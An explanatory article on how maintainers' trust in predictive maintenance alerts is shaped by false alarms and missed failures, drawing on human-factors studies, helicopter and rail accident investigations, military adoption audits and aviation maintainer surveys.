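Airlines were still struggling with false alarms in 2026. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that repair shops are changing their strategies to balance accuracy against risk.

Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025) write in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* that a supplier who never retires old alerts can cause fatigue and distrust among airlines. Their example is a valve that controls cooling air on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its main fault, a torn seal, had become a leading cause of schedule interruptions across the fleet, and Boeing built an alert that detected the tear as it began. The valve's maker then introduced a modification that largely fixed the problem, which made the alert obsolete on modified valves. Boeing has been suppressing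 the alert for airlines that report making the change, but there were so many valves to modify that the process has taken years and is still going on. An airline that modifies its valves without telling Boeing could keep receiving the obsolete alerts.

Boeing's catalogue contains thousands of alerts, too many to check each one's precision by hand. Sindewald and colleagues therefore propose using airlines' responses to decide which alerts to check first, starting with those that airlines mostly reject or allow to expire. They add that an alert can do badly on this measure for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as gaps in the data or a shortage of spare parts.

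## What happens after a missed failure

A false alarm wastes a technician's morning, and she may forget it by the end of the week. If an engine seizes on the motorway without an alert, she has to rescue the driver and explain to her manager why the tool missed the failure. She also has reason to wonder about every other truck she left alone that week because it had no alert.

How much one missed failure should change a technician's view of the predictions depends on what she already knew. A technician in the truck fleet sees about 31 breakdowns a year with no high-severity alert beforehand, so she learns almost nothing new from one more.

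A helicopter gearbox is different, because most maintainers will never see one fail in flight. Suppose a maintainer is 90 percent sure that her monitor is a good one that catches nine gearbox failures in ten, and allows a 10 percent chance that it is a poor one that catches one in ten. Years of uneventful flying should not change this estimate, because neither kind of monitor produces alerts for a healthy gearbox. But a single missed failure should lower her confidence from 90 percent to 50. A good monitor misses one failure in ten and a poor one misses nine in ten, so the two possibilities now have equal weights of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9. A steep loss of trust after a miss can therefore be reasonable.

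### Misses and reliance in the laboratory

Meyer's articles of 2001 and 2004 led to the prediction that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this in two experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system failures. An automated aid helped them detect the failures. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

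If an aid often misses failures, the pilot can't assume all is well when it gives no alert. She has to keep checking the gauges herself, which takes attention away from her other tasks, flying and searching. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, a related drone study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded where pilots looked. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60 percent of the time, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and the other with a high threshold that produced misses. The results again fitted Meyer's distinction.

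False alarms can damage both kinds of response, but in the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, misses did not slow the students' answers to true alarms.

After a miss, technicians in a workshop may therefore respond to alerts as before but do extra inspections and precautionary repairs on trucks with no alert. All of the tool's savings in the truck fleet came from repairs that technicians no longer did, so a surprise breakdown that made them nervous could cost the company more than the tow.

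Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid's errors damaged trust more when they occurred on tasks that people found easy. A technician may therefore lose more trust in a tool for missing a coolant leak that left a puddle under the truck than for missing a hairline crack inside a gear, even though the crack is far more dangerous.

### Algorithm aversion

People may also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments on forecasting either the success of business school applicants or how American states rank by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person (usually themselves), both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus should depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's.

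The human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's on the applicants and 90 to 97 percent more on the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after bad advice, people reduced their reliance on a computer's advice more than on a human's. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. This is compatible with the 2015 result, because the participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail first. The experienced forecasters in the study relied on algorithms less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Filiz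 and colleagues (2021) found that aversion to algorithms shrinks when people repeat a task many times and get feedback.

Maintenance differs from these experiments in ways that could change the result. Every forecast in the 2015 studies was off by some amount, so participants saw many small errors and no missed failures. They also made a single choice between model and human, while a technician can keep using the tool and inspect more vehicles. Dietvorst and colleagues give good reason to expect technicians to overreact to visible errors, but their figures don't show how long this would last in a depot.

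### G-REDL: warnings that nobody saw, and one that engineers misread

On 1 April 2009 the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter, registered G-REDL, broke up on a flight from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen. The rotor came off, and all 16 people aboard died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), the official investigation by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the gearbox's planet gears, which circle a central gear and carry the load to the rotor.

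HUMS monitored the gearbox by analysing vibration and recording warnings from chip detectors, which are magnetic plugs that catch metal particles shed into the oil. A particle that bridged a detector's contacts for 15 seconds triggered a warning.

The vibration analysis missed the crack. The readings crossed no relevant threshold, and the manufacturer's specialists said afterwards that even their additional indicators would not have led them to propose maintenance. A newer anomaly detection method, applied to the same data after the accident, detected no anomaly either. Vibration from a planet bearing is faint and the bearing moves around the gearbox, so a sensor on the casing picks it up poorly.

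On 24 March, eight days before the accident, HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the chip detector next to the failing gear, but nobody at the base saw them. A memory card that held about ten hours of recording carried the data to a ground computer. The helicopter had run for more than ten hours that day, and the card had apparently not closed down properly. When a card didn't close down properly, the computer's summary screens showed no alerts and it printed no health report, although anyone who opened the right menu could still find the warnings. The operator had met the problem before but did not know that it could hide alerts.

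On 25 March the card worked, and the alerts appeared. Engineers took the helicopter off the rest of the day's flights. A first inspection of the detectors found nothing, and a later one found a single particle 2.88 millimetres long. The particle was a real warning, but the engineer who found it did not think it unusual. The operator had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and in the engineer's experience that job had left particles unrelated to gear failure in other helicopters' gearboxes.

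The engineers still took it seriously enough to plan a gearbox change. They also phoned the manufacturer about an odd vibration trend in another part of the gearbox, later traced to an error in the ground computer. They did not use the standard report form. The manufacturer's specialist thought the particles were in a different section of the gearbox, and his colleagues thought the engineers had already done the checks in the manual. The colleagues replied that the helicopter could fly the next morning if the remaining checks found nothing abnormal.

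The engineers used a generic guide with no pictures to identify the particle as silver or cadmium plating, which the guide listed as unimportant, and they cancelled the gearbox change. They did not open that section of the gearbox to look for more particles on a ring of magnets inside, as the manual required. Laboratory tests after the accident showed that the particle had come from the gear that failed.

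The engineers checked the detectors at every return to Aberdeen for the next 31 flying hours and found nothing. A clean check after a suspicious particle turned out to be weak evidence that a gearbox was sound. In March 2011 another of the operator's helicopters produced gear-steel particles, passed 25 hours of close monitoring without any more, and went back to normal checks. A routine inspection found new particles 87 flying hours after the first. This time the operator removed the gearbox, and one of its planet gears had five damaged areas.

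A similar accident in Brunei in 1980, which killed 12 people, also followed a misreading. Debris had collected in the gearbox for six weeks, but maintenance staff misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term in the manual and thought the amount was within limits.

### LN-OJF: a monitor that gave no sign

On 29 April 2016 the rotor came off a later model of the Super Puma, an EC 225 LP (since renamed H225) registered LN-OJF, near Turøy in Norway. All 13 people aboard died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) again found a fatigue crack in a planet gear. The maintainers had no warning sign to misread, because the vibration data showed no rising trend and the detectors had caught no metal in the 260 flying hours since the operator installed the gearbox. The investigators found no fault in the detectors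 or in how staff had inspected them.

The crack had grown beneath the surface of the gear and released little debris. The chip detection system also caught only about 12 percent of particles from that part of the gearbox. As a rough illustration, if each particle has an independent 12 percent chance of being caught, the system has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one when a gear sheds 20 particles, but only a 32 percent chance when it sheds three. The system could work well on gears that shed many particles and still miss a cracked gear that sheds few.

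Engineers had not fully understood this after G-REDL. The 2009 changes assumed that a failing gear would shed enough metal for a detector to find it. That July, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replied to one of the early recommendations that its actions were appropriate for the conditions identified so far, and the AAIB rated the response adequate and closed the recommendation. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, a review of lessons from the accident, those actions did not address the limits of the detection system's design.

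### East Palestine: a reading below the threshold

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Railways use trackside hot-box detectors to measure the temperature of passing bearings. According to WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment*, three of them measured the bearing at 38, then 103, then 253 degrees Fahrenheit above air temperature over about 30 miles. Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying toxic chemicals.

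Norfolk Southern's rule was to stop a train at 170 degrees, so the second detector, in Salem, sent only a low-priority alert to a remote desk and nothing to the crew. PBS reported that one analyst, working from home, was watching alerts from the railway's entire network and did not see the one from Salem. He told investigators that he had no formal lunch or toilet breaks. Even if he had seen the alert, the company's rules did not call for any action after one elevated reading.

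The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, listed the failure of trackside monitoring to diagnose the failing wheel bearing in time among the safety issues in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*. The Federal Railroad Administration's investigation also criticised the railway's procedures and inadequate staffing for passing on detector information, according to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment*.

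The distance between detectors also mattered. The bearing's reading rose by 150 degrees over the roughly 20 miles after Salem. If it rose steadily, it passed 170 degrees about nine miles beyond Salem, where there was no detector. This estimate is rough because investigators concluded that the Salem detector had not recorded the bearing's true temperature.

### Where each warning was lost

| Case | What the monitor recorded | What people knew | Where it went wrong |
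|---|---|---|---|
| G-REDL, vibration | Nothing unusual | Nothing | The monitor missed the crack |
| G-REDL, 24 March | 667 chip warnings | Nothing | The computer did not display them |
| G-REDL, 25 March | 170 chip warnings, one particle found | Engineers and the manufacturer knew of a particle | People misread and miscommunicated |
| LN-OJF | Nothing unusual | Nothing | The monitor missed the crack |
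| East Palestine, Salem | 103 degrees above the air | A low-priority alert reached the desk, and nobody saw it | The rule required no action |

Missed failures can look alike to maintainers, since in each case a part failed and nobody stopped the machine, but they call for different changes in trust. After LN-OJF, maintainers had good reason to rely less on clean detectors. The chip warnings on G-REDL were arguably a reason to take that detector more seriously, although the investigators never explained why it had recorded so many. A maintainer who hears only that "the system didn't catch it" will trust the sensor less every time, even when the fault lay in a screen or a telephone call.

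A lower threshold would have helped only at Salem, where a rule to stop at 100 degrees would have stopped the train. It would not have made the ground computer display the warnings on 24 March, and it could not have found debris that never reached the detectors on LN-OJF.

### More inspections and lower thresholds

Regulators responded to both helicopter accidents by adding human checks. Ten days after G-REDL crashed, EASA ordered operators to inspect the detector nearest the planet gears every 10 flying hours or after the last flight of the day, instead of every 25 hours. Operators also had to search their records for particles they had not followed up, and remove the ring of magnets, which had kept debris from reaching another detector. The manufacturer issued a new particle guide with colour pictures.

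After LN-OJF, the Norwegian and British aviation authorities grounded both Super Puma models within two weeks, and EASA followed about a month after the accident. EASA let them fly again in October 2016, on conditions that included checking the chip detectors every 10 flying hours instead of every 50 and the oil filter every 10 instead of every 400. Operators then had to inspect the oil cooler too, after it turned out to trap the largest particles before they reached the filter. Norway and Britain kept their bans for nearly ten months longer. They lifted them after the manufacturer cut the planet gears' permitted life from 1,650 flying hours to 1,100 and planned a new magnetic plug that catches 50 percent of particles instead of 12. On the same rough assumption as before, the new plug would raise the chance of catching at least one of three particles from 32 to about 88 percent.

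The Accident Investigation Board Norway agreed that these measures probably reduced the risk but warned that extra tasks create more opportunities for maintenance errors. It noted that people's interpretation of particles had been a weakness in both the G-REDL and Brunei accidents, and questioned relying on the detection and interpretation of fragments of a few square millimetres. It recommended that the manufacturer redesign the gearbox and that regulators require designs in which no internal failure can be catastrophic.

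Closer attention to particles seems to have led to more gearbox removals. Jarvis and Sleight report that in 2010 G-REDL's operator sent gearboxes from its own fleet for repair seven times because of particles. The manufacturer had recorded only nine cases of planet gear surface damage on that model, across all operators, from 2001 to 2009. The two counts measure different things and the manufacturer's was incomplete, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of increase. Some of the removals were justified. In July 2010, for example, a workshop found that failed bearings had caused the particles.

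Lowering the alert threshold has a more predictable downside. In the truck fleet illustration, moving from the high-severity setting to the loose one catches 49 more breakdowns in 10,000 truck-weeks and adds 1,249 false alarms, or about 25 for each extra breakdown caught. A manager who makes that change after one bad breakdown gives technicians a reason to trust the absence of an alert again, but the added false alarms give them more reason to doubt the alerts they do get.

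A missed failure can also create pressure for more monitoring, as it did with the Super Puma. Until the mid-1980s, operators routinely had gearbox oil analysed for microscopic metal. In 1986 the manufacturer withdrew its support for the method, partly because sloppy use had caused unjustified removals, and stated that waiting for the conventional warnings never endangered an aircraft. After the G-REDL accident, the AAIB recommended that the manufacturer add another means of detecting gearbox damage, such as analysis of debris in the oil.

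Fortune (2024) reported that after the East Palestine derailment, the six biggest American railways promised to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and adopt a common rule to stop any train with a bearing more than 170 degrees above the air temperature. Neither change would have altered the outcome in East Palestine. The detectors there already averaged 15 miles apart, because one gap was 10 miles and the next 20, and Norfolk Southern already used the 170-degree rule. The company did put two people on the monitoring desk and was trying for three. A second analyst makes it more likely that somebody sees an alert, but does not help if the company's rules call for no action. Roll Call (2024) noted that the federal government neither requires nor regulates the detectors, and that the NTSB asked for federal standards for the detectors and for how railways respond to them.

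### How trust comes back

After a missed failure, trust can recover on its own if the system works and people keep watching it. Trust recovered fully in Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator but not in Lee and Moray's simulated plant, perhaps because the drivers could watch the car steer correctly again, while operators on manual control saw little of the automatic controller. Maintainers are in a worse position than either group, because they get direct evidence that a monitor now catches a rare failure only when the same kind of failure happens again.

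Researchers have tested what a person or machine can do to restore trust faster. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. Participants who saw the aid make errors distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when this wasn't warranted. Telling maintainers why a monitor missed a crack may therefore restore more trust than its reliability justifies.

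The timing of an attempt to repair trust can also matter. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) put 319 people through a simulated office evacuation in which a robot guide first made a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better, or an extra reason to trust the robot each restored trust when it came as the robot next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. If this carries over to maintenance, a supplier that has corrected its model should mention the correction in the next relevant alert, when the technician has a decision to make, as well as in a bulletin the day after the breakdown.

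Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that failed several times and then apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to improve. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial did worst. A vibration monitor has no obvious equivalent of a robot's apology or promise, and nobody in these experiments faced real danger.

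No published study appears to have measured maintainers' trust in a prediction system before and after it missed a failure. The accident investigators recorded what engineers did and had no reason to measure other engineers' later opinions of HUMS. The truck fleet's records contain many breakdowns without an alert. Researchers could use them to check whether, in the weeks after such a breakdown, a technician repairs more of her other trucks that have no alerts and normal readings. Harris and Yellen did not report such a test. They also left out the three weeks after each breakdown for the truck that broke down, which is when a nervous technician would be most likely to open its engine again.

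## How naval, military and airline maintainers took up predictions

The U.S. Defense Department issued its first policy memorandum on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the military services were running pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on predictions. Doubts about accuracy explain some of the delay. Short staffing, paperwork and the supply of parts also contribute, and can stop maintainers from acting even on predictions they believe.

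### Two demonstrations on one ship

Navy officials told GAO that in the service's first demonstration of predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the system's prompts (the services' word for alerts). The officials said several problems, including incorrect algorithms, had made the sailors sceptical. The Navy then ran a second demonstration on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and coaching for the crew. This time the crew acted on prompts more often, and officials said the sailors had begun to see that the idea was valid.

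GAO's account gives no rates, so the crew may have gone from acting on no prompts to acting on one in ten, or on nearly all of them. It also doesn't include how many prompts were right in either demonstration. If most of the original prompts were wrong, the crew was right to ignore them, and acting on more prompts later was an improvement only if the prompts had become accurate enough to justify it.

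The Navy changed the algorithms and added the coaching at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Better algorithms alone might have persuaded the crew after a few confirmed faults. Coaching alone might also have raised the rate, but with the original algorithms it would have taught sailors to act on wrong prompts. Other things had changed too, since any sailors still aboard from the first demonstration had seen such prompts before, and the whole crew could tell the Navy cared enough to try again.

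What the Navy should pay for depends on the separate effects of the corrected algorithms and the coaching. It can send a corrected algorithm to every ship with the same equipment, but it has to coach each new crew. To measure each effect, it would need to give some ships only the corrected algorithms and others only the coaching.

Officials from all four services told GAO that staff who did not know the concept resisted pilot projects at first. This suggests that unfamiliarity can cause resistance even when the algorithms are sound, although the officials did not say how accurate the predictions were in the other pilot projects.

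### Replacing a part that still works

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) came out six months before GAO's review. The auditors had planned to check whether predictive maintenance met its cost and availability goals, but they had to drop that question because the services had not fully adopted it on any weapon system. They defined full adoption as regularly replacing parts based on forecasts, rather than doing so only in a test or pilot project.

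An Air Force official told the auditors that moving from "fly to fail" to "fly to forecast" had been hard. Maintainers were not always comfortable replacing a working part on computer data alone. Army officials described the same reluctance. Airlines had met this reluctance earlier. According to *It ain't broke, but still fix it*, a July 2019 article in Air Force Times, Delta had used predictive maintenance for years and warned the Air Force that one of the hardest parts would be teaching maintainers to replace parts that had not broken yet.

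Yet preventive maintenance has always required maintainers to replace working parts. The difference may be that a prediction carries less authority than a manual. A mechanic who changes a pump at 1,000 flying hours, as the manual specifies, doesn't have to justify herself. If she changes it at 700 hours because a program rated it high-risk, she may have to explain why she removed a pump that looks healthy. If she damages a pipe during the job, she can't say that the manual required the work.

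Air Force officials told the DoD Inspector General that maintainers need to understand the reasons behind the thresholds for removing a part. Early training did not cover this. When GAO visited Army units in April 2022, it saw basic instruction on transferring data from vehicles and aircraft and using the dashboards. Army officials said that teaching users was hard because so few systems could make predictions yet, so they were left teaching "theory of operation".

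The Navy official who answered the audit rejected its call for better-tailored training, saying that courses already existed and that practitioners, such as reliability and engineering staff, had to take them. But the sailors who receive the prompts are a different group, and the Navy itself had coached the crew in the shipboard trial.

Maintainers are also reluctant to do less work. Officials from the four services told GAO that staff hesitate to change preventive maintenance without understanding why. They also said it was especially important not to set aside safety-critical preventive maintenance, and that staff must be sure of the analysis before extending a maintenance interval. This caution is reasonable, but it limits savings, since all the savings in the truck fleet came from repairs that technicians stopped doing.

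### Staff, paperwork and parts

Between fiscal years 2007 and 2021, the number of uniformed maintainers in the four services fell by about 29,000, while aircraft and vehicles aged and new ones became more complex. Air Force staff told GAO that they had too few people for the existing work. Predictive maintenance should eventually reduce that work by preventing breakdowns, but officials expected it to add work at first, while skilled people learn the new methods and teach them to newcomers. Military personnel also change posts every few years, so those who do the extra work may leave before the workload falls.

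Maintainers at one location GAO visited said that they had to document predictive work separately, which took time from more urgent jobs. Even a little paperwork can make it better to wait than to act on a prediction. Suppose a prompt to replace a pump is right half the time, replacement takes five hours, and repairing the damage after a failure takes 12. Waiting takes six hours on average, so replacing the pump saves an hour. If the crew must also spend an hour and a half on a separate record, replacement takes six and a half hours and waiting is better. The prompt is still as accurate as before, and the crew may trust it just as much.

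These figures are illustrative and count only the crew's hours. The Navy might still want the pump replaced, because a failure at sea can have consequences far greater than 12 hours of labour. But the crew does the paperwork, and the fleet gets much of the benefit.

Saving time can also lead to staff cuts, because the services use maintenance hours to decide how many people a unit needs. In 2018 an Army transportation company in Hawaii used predictive methods to adjust tasks such as oil changes and saved 6,100 hours of labour in a year, roughly the work of three full-time people. The Army exempted the company from staff cuts so that it could use the time on other repairs, and the Navy was drafting a similar rule for aircraft maintainers. Officials admitted that these measures were not a permanent solution. Maintainers who expect their unit to lose a position if it saves hours have a reason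 to ignore the tool, although GAO does not report anyone giving that reason.

Another obstacle is that the services often stock fewer spare parts than predictive maintenance may need, and buying more can take anywhere from days to years. Air Force officials said that shortages had limited predictive work on the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker. A crew without a spare can take one from another aircraft, but then it has two jobs to do and the other aircraft is out of service. But predictions can also reduce demand for some parts by showing that maintainers have been replacing them too early.

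Units normally hand in a broken part to get a good one, but the Navy and Air Force arranged exceptions for their pilot projects so that maintainers could exchange parts that were only expected to fail. The pilots therefore give too favorable a picture of wider use, because maintainers elsewhere may ignore the same prompts if replacements are harder to get.

The Defense Department also had no universal supply code for parts that maintainers removed because of a prediction, before they failed, the DoD Inspector General found. Without a label, the depot cannot easily tell that a healthy-looking pump was sent in because of a prediction. It may record "no fault found", and nobody can check the predictions against the depot's findings. The department agreed to standardise a method and expected to have a new code and tag by December 2022.

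Commanders have reason to delay repairs for predicted faults, because taking a working aircraft out of service lowers the number available today, and the failure it prevents might have come months later, under someone else's command. Army and Marine Corps officials argued that predictive maintenance can lower commanders' operational risk, and Army officials said that commanders would need training in it too.

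### Forecasts that suit the supply system

The Air Force uses two kinds of prediction. Sensor-based algorithms look for signs that a component on a particular aircraft is wearing out. Enhanced reliability-centred maintenance uses decades of maintenance and supply records to estimate how long each type of part lasts.

According to Air Force Times, the Air Force began testing sensor alerts on C-5 cargo aircraft in October 2018. The alerts were helpful, but supply problems got in the way. The Air Force settled on a programme of about 80 percent forecasts from past records and about 20 percent sensor alerts. Forecasts from records can look up to two years ahead, which leaves time to order parts.

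That choice solved a supply problem but may have made the predictions harder to believe. A maintainer may be able to check a sensor alert, because it points to something about this aircraft, such as a rising temperature. A forecast from records is based on the age at which similar parts usually fail. Suppose that one valve in five would fail within 100 hours after the forecast's replacement date. Replacing them all on that date is sensible if failures are costly enough, but four of every five valves removed would have lasted more than another 100 hours. Maintainers therefore see mostly good valves, with no sensor reading to explain why they were replaced.

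In January 2022 the Air Force was tracking 16 types of aircraft with its toolkit for both kinds of prediction. The toolkit produced monthly reports of how many parts maintainers had removed because of a forecast. This was more than the other services gave the auditors, but the count doesn't show how many forecasts maintainers didn't act on, or how many removed parts were close to failure.

The Air Force later made the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) its official system for predictive maintenance. Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* describes PANDA as software that turns logistics data into maintenance alerts. The Rapid Sustainment Office, which runs the Air Force programme, developed it with the company C3 AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force’s AI-Powered Toolkit Designated as System of Record for Condition-Based Maintenance*.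 The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page lists the same two methods of prediction and says the programme saves thousands of maintenance hours a year.

Official status can also raise the number of removals without raising trust, if supervisors check that maintainers follow the system's list.

### A tool that airmen built

Airmen who worked on the C-130J transport aircraft built a different kind of system because the aircraft's own diagnostics were inadequate. Roza (2026) reports in *How airmen are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* that the Air Force did not buy access to detailed system data with the aircraft because it believed the aircraft could largely diagnose itself. Some faults then appeared that even the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, could not predict. Aaron Cordroch, a retired master sergeant who helped develop the new system, compared the result to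 a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what.

Airmen responded with what they call "swaptronics", which means replacing the part most likely to have failed and, if the fault remains, the next most likely one. The parts often cost tens of thousands of dollars each. In one case, Cordroch and his colleagues replaced every part in a system.

The airmen's solution was the Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System (AMATS), which analyses the aircraft's fault data to find what broke and why, and forecasts when it might break again. Roza puts the savings so far at $180 million, which suggests that maintainers use the system but doesn't show how often they follow its advice or how often the advice is right.

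Airmen could find AMATS easier to accept than a forecast from an office. Some of its developers have done maintenance work themselves, which may give airmen more confidence in its purpose. It also starts by explaining a fault that has already appeared and that the maintainer wants to fix. She can test the explanation the same day by replacing the part and seeing whether the fault clears. If the diagnoses prove right, she has some reason to believe the system's forecasts too, although forecasting is harder and a good record in diagnosis doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

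It also visibly saves maintainers time. Cordroch blamed much of their poor morale on "feeling like our time is being wasted", for example by 12 hours of troubleshooting that did not find the cause. Crews notice when the tool spares them such a shift, but they never see the breakdown they avoid by replacing a part before it fails.

AMATS has not replaced experience. In *86th AMXS navigates the temperament of maintenance*, published by Ramstein Air Base in Germany, two maintainers at the base said that experience still matters. One of them described watching the C-130J's trend data to see which engines would need more work.

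### Progress since 2022

GAO made 16 recommendations to the services in December 2022. By January 2026 it had closed nine as implemented and left seven open.

| Service | Office in charge | Implementation plan | Metrics and goals | Monitoring of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Done | Done | Open | Open |
| Marine Corps | Done | Open | Open | Open |
| Navy | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Air Force | Done | Done | Open | Open |

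The services have mostly decided who is in charge of predictive maintenance and what they intend to do, but only the Navy has satisfied GAO that it can measure the results. The Army expects to develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 and its monitoring procedures by June 2026, but as of January 2026 GAO had received no update on either.

The Navy now reports on predictive maintenance every year and has a dashboard for it. GAO's examples of the Navy's metrics are scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. These could show whether predictive maintenance is working, but they don't measure whether crews act on prompts, which was the problem in the shipboard trial. If unscheduled work stayed high, the Navy could not tell from these metrics whether the predictions were wrong or sailors were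 ignoring good ones.

In Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (October 2026), Nicholaus Saacks said a new Army tool aims to take "cognitive and administrative burden off the soldiers". A tool that filled in the separate records would remove one of the reasons maintainers gave GAO for not doing predictive work, whatever they thought of the predictions.

### What maintainers say in surveys

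Civil aviation has moved faster, at least in signing up for predictive maintenance. *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (Batey, 2026) reports that speakers at a February 2026 conference said the overwhelming majority of business aviation customers use their manufacturer's predictive maintenance. However, a customer can count as a user even if its mechanics ignore most of the alerts.

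In *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2026) at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University report on an online survey that ran from June 2025 to February 2026 and received 102 complete responses. About 36 percent came from technicians, 33 percent from maintenance managers and 30 percent from people in other roles, so only about 37 technicians completed it. The next table groups the answers to seven of the survey's questions. The middle answer was "neutral" in the questions about trust and "somewhat" in the others.

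| Question | Two most positive answers | Middle answer | Two most negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with maintenance tasks | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 21% | 52% | 28% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Would trust an AI agent to decide without me | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's | 23% | 34% | 43% |
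| Important to understand how AI decides | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Important to be able to override AI | 89% | 7% | 4% |

Miller and colleagues conclude that maintainers think highly of AI but have little trust in it, since 72 percent believe it can make accurate and timely decisions and only 37 percent trust it. Much of that gap comes from counting "somewhat" confident answers in the 72 percent but leaving neutral answers out of the 37 percent. If only the two most positive answers count in both cases, fewer people are confident in AI's accuracy (21 percent) than trust it to assist (37 percent). Their statement that 70 percent don't trust AI to make decisions has the same problem, because about half of that group were neutral.

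The demand for control is much clearer, with nearly nine in ten respondents calling the ability to override AI extremely or very important and eight in ten saying the same about understanding how it decides. However, people who volunteer for an online survey on trust in AI may differ from those who don't. Even a random sample of 102 people would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way around the 37 percent.

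An earlier survey by Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024), *Fostering trust in artificial intelligence in commercial aviation*, covered 310 professionals from across US commercial aviation, not only maintainers.

For *Predictive Data Analytics in Aviation Maintenance*, Wilson, Mrusek and colleagues (2022) ran an eight-question pilot survey of 28 Embry-Riddle maintenance students in the United States and Singapore, 21 of whom had maintained aircraft on active military duty. The students were more confident about technicians using predictive technology to troubleshoot a fault than to schedule repairs. The paper's example of scheduling is a technician who delays a routine repair on an algorithm's advice. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests, but the pattern fits the military's experience. Maintainers appear more willing to accept help with a fault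 they can see than to replace a working part, or leave an old one in place, because of a forecast.

None of these surveys measured behaviour. Miller and colleagues asked about AI in general, after giving examples that ranged from engine diagnostics to inspection and work planning, so some respondents may have been thinking of tools that never issue failure alerts. Practical obstacles and managers' instructions also affect whether maintainers act on the views they report. The answers of the 89 percent who want to be able to override AI don't show how often they would do so or whether their overrides would be right.

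The Navy had the opposite difficulty, because it could see what the crew did but had to rely on officials to explain why. Airlines could record both. If maintainers who left an alert alone recorded the reason, such as "looks wrong", "no part" or "no time", the supplier could tell which alerts they distrusted and which they believed but could not act on.

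## Ways to bring trust into line with accuracy

When a supplier learns which alerts maintainers distrust, persuading them to trust those alerts more helps only if the alerts are accurate. A remedy that raises trust in accurate and false alerts alike prevents some breakdowns but also adds needless repairs. A useful test therefore measures whether maintainers got better at telling accurate alerts from false ones, but many tests measure only how much people say they trust the system.

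### Alerts with a stated probability

Most alerts are either on or off. In *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alarm with several levels, which used colours or spoken words to show how likely it was that something was wrong. Participants tracked a moving target while watching four numbers for signs of a problem. The graded alarm helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

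Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments*, compared a graded alarm with an on-off one. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more, and did better on both the monitoring task and their other task. When they could check alarms against the raw data, checking worsened their performance on the other task with the on-off alarm but not with the graded one.

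Grading alerts could save money in a workshop too. In 10,000 truck-weeks, the truck fleet had 262 high-severity alerts, which preceded 36 breakdowns. Suppose the software could give 60 of those alerts a 40 percent chance of breakdown and the other 202 a 6 percent chance, with 24 breakdowns following the first group and 12 following the second. If a $575 repair prevents a $5,000 breakdown, repairing after every alert costs about $151,000 and ignoring them all costs $180,000. Repairing only after the 40 percent alerts costs about $95,000, including the 12 breakdowns that still happen.

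The saving depends on the software being able to tell the two groups apart. If it can't, new labels add nothing.

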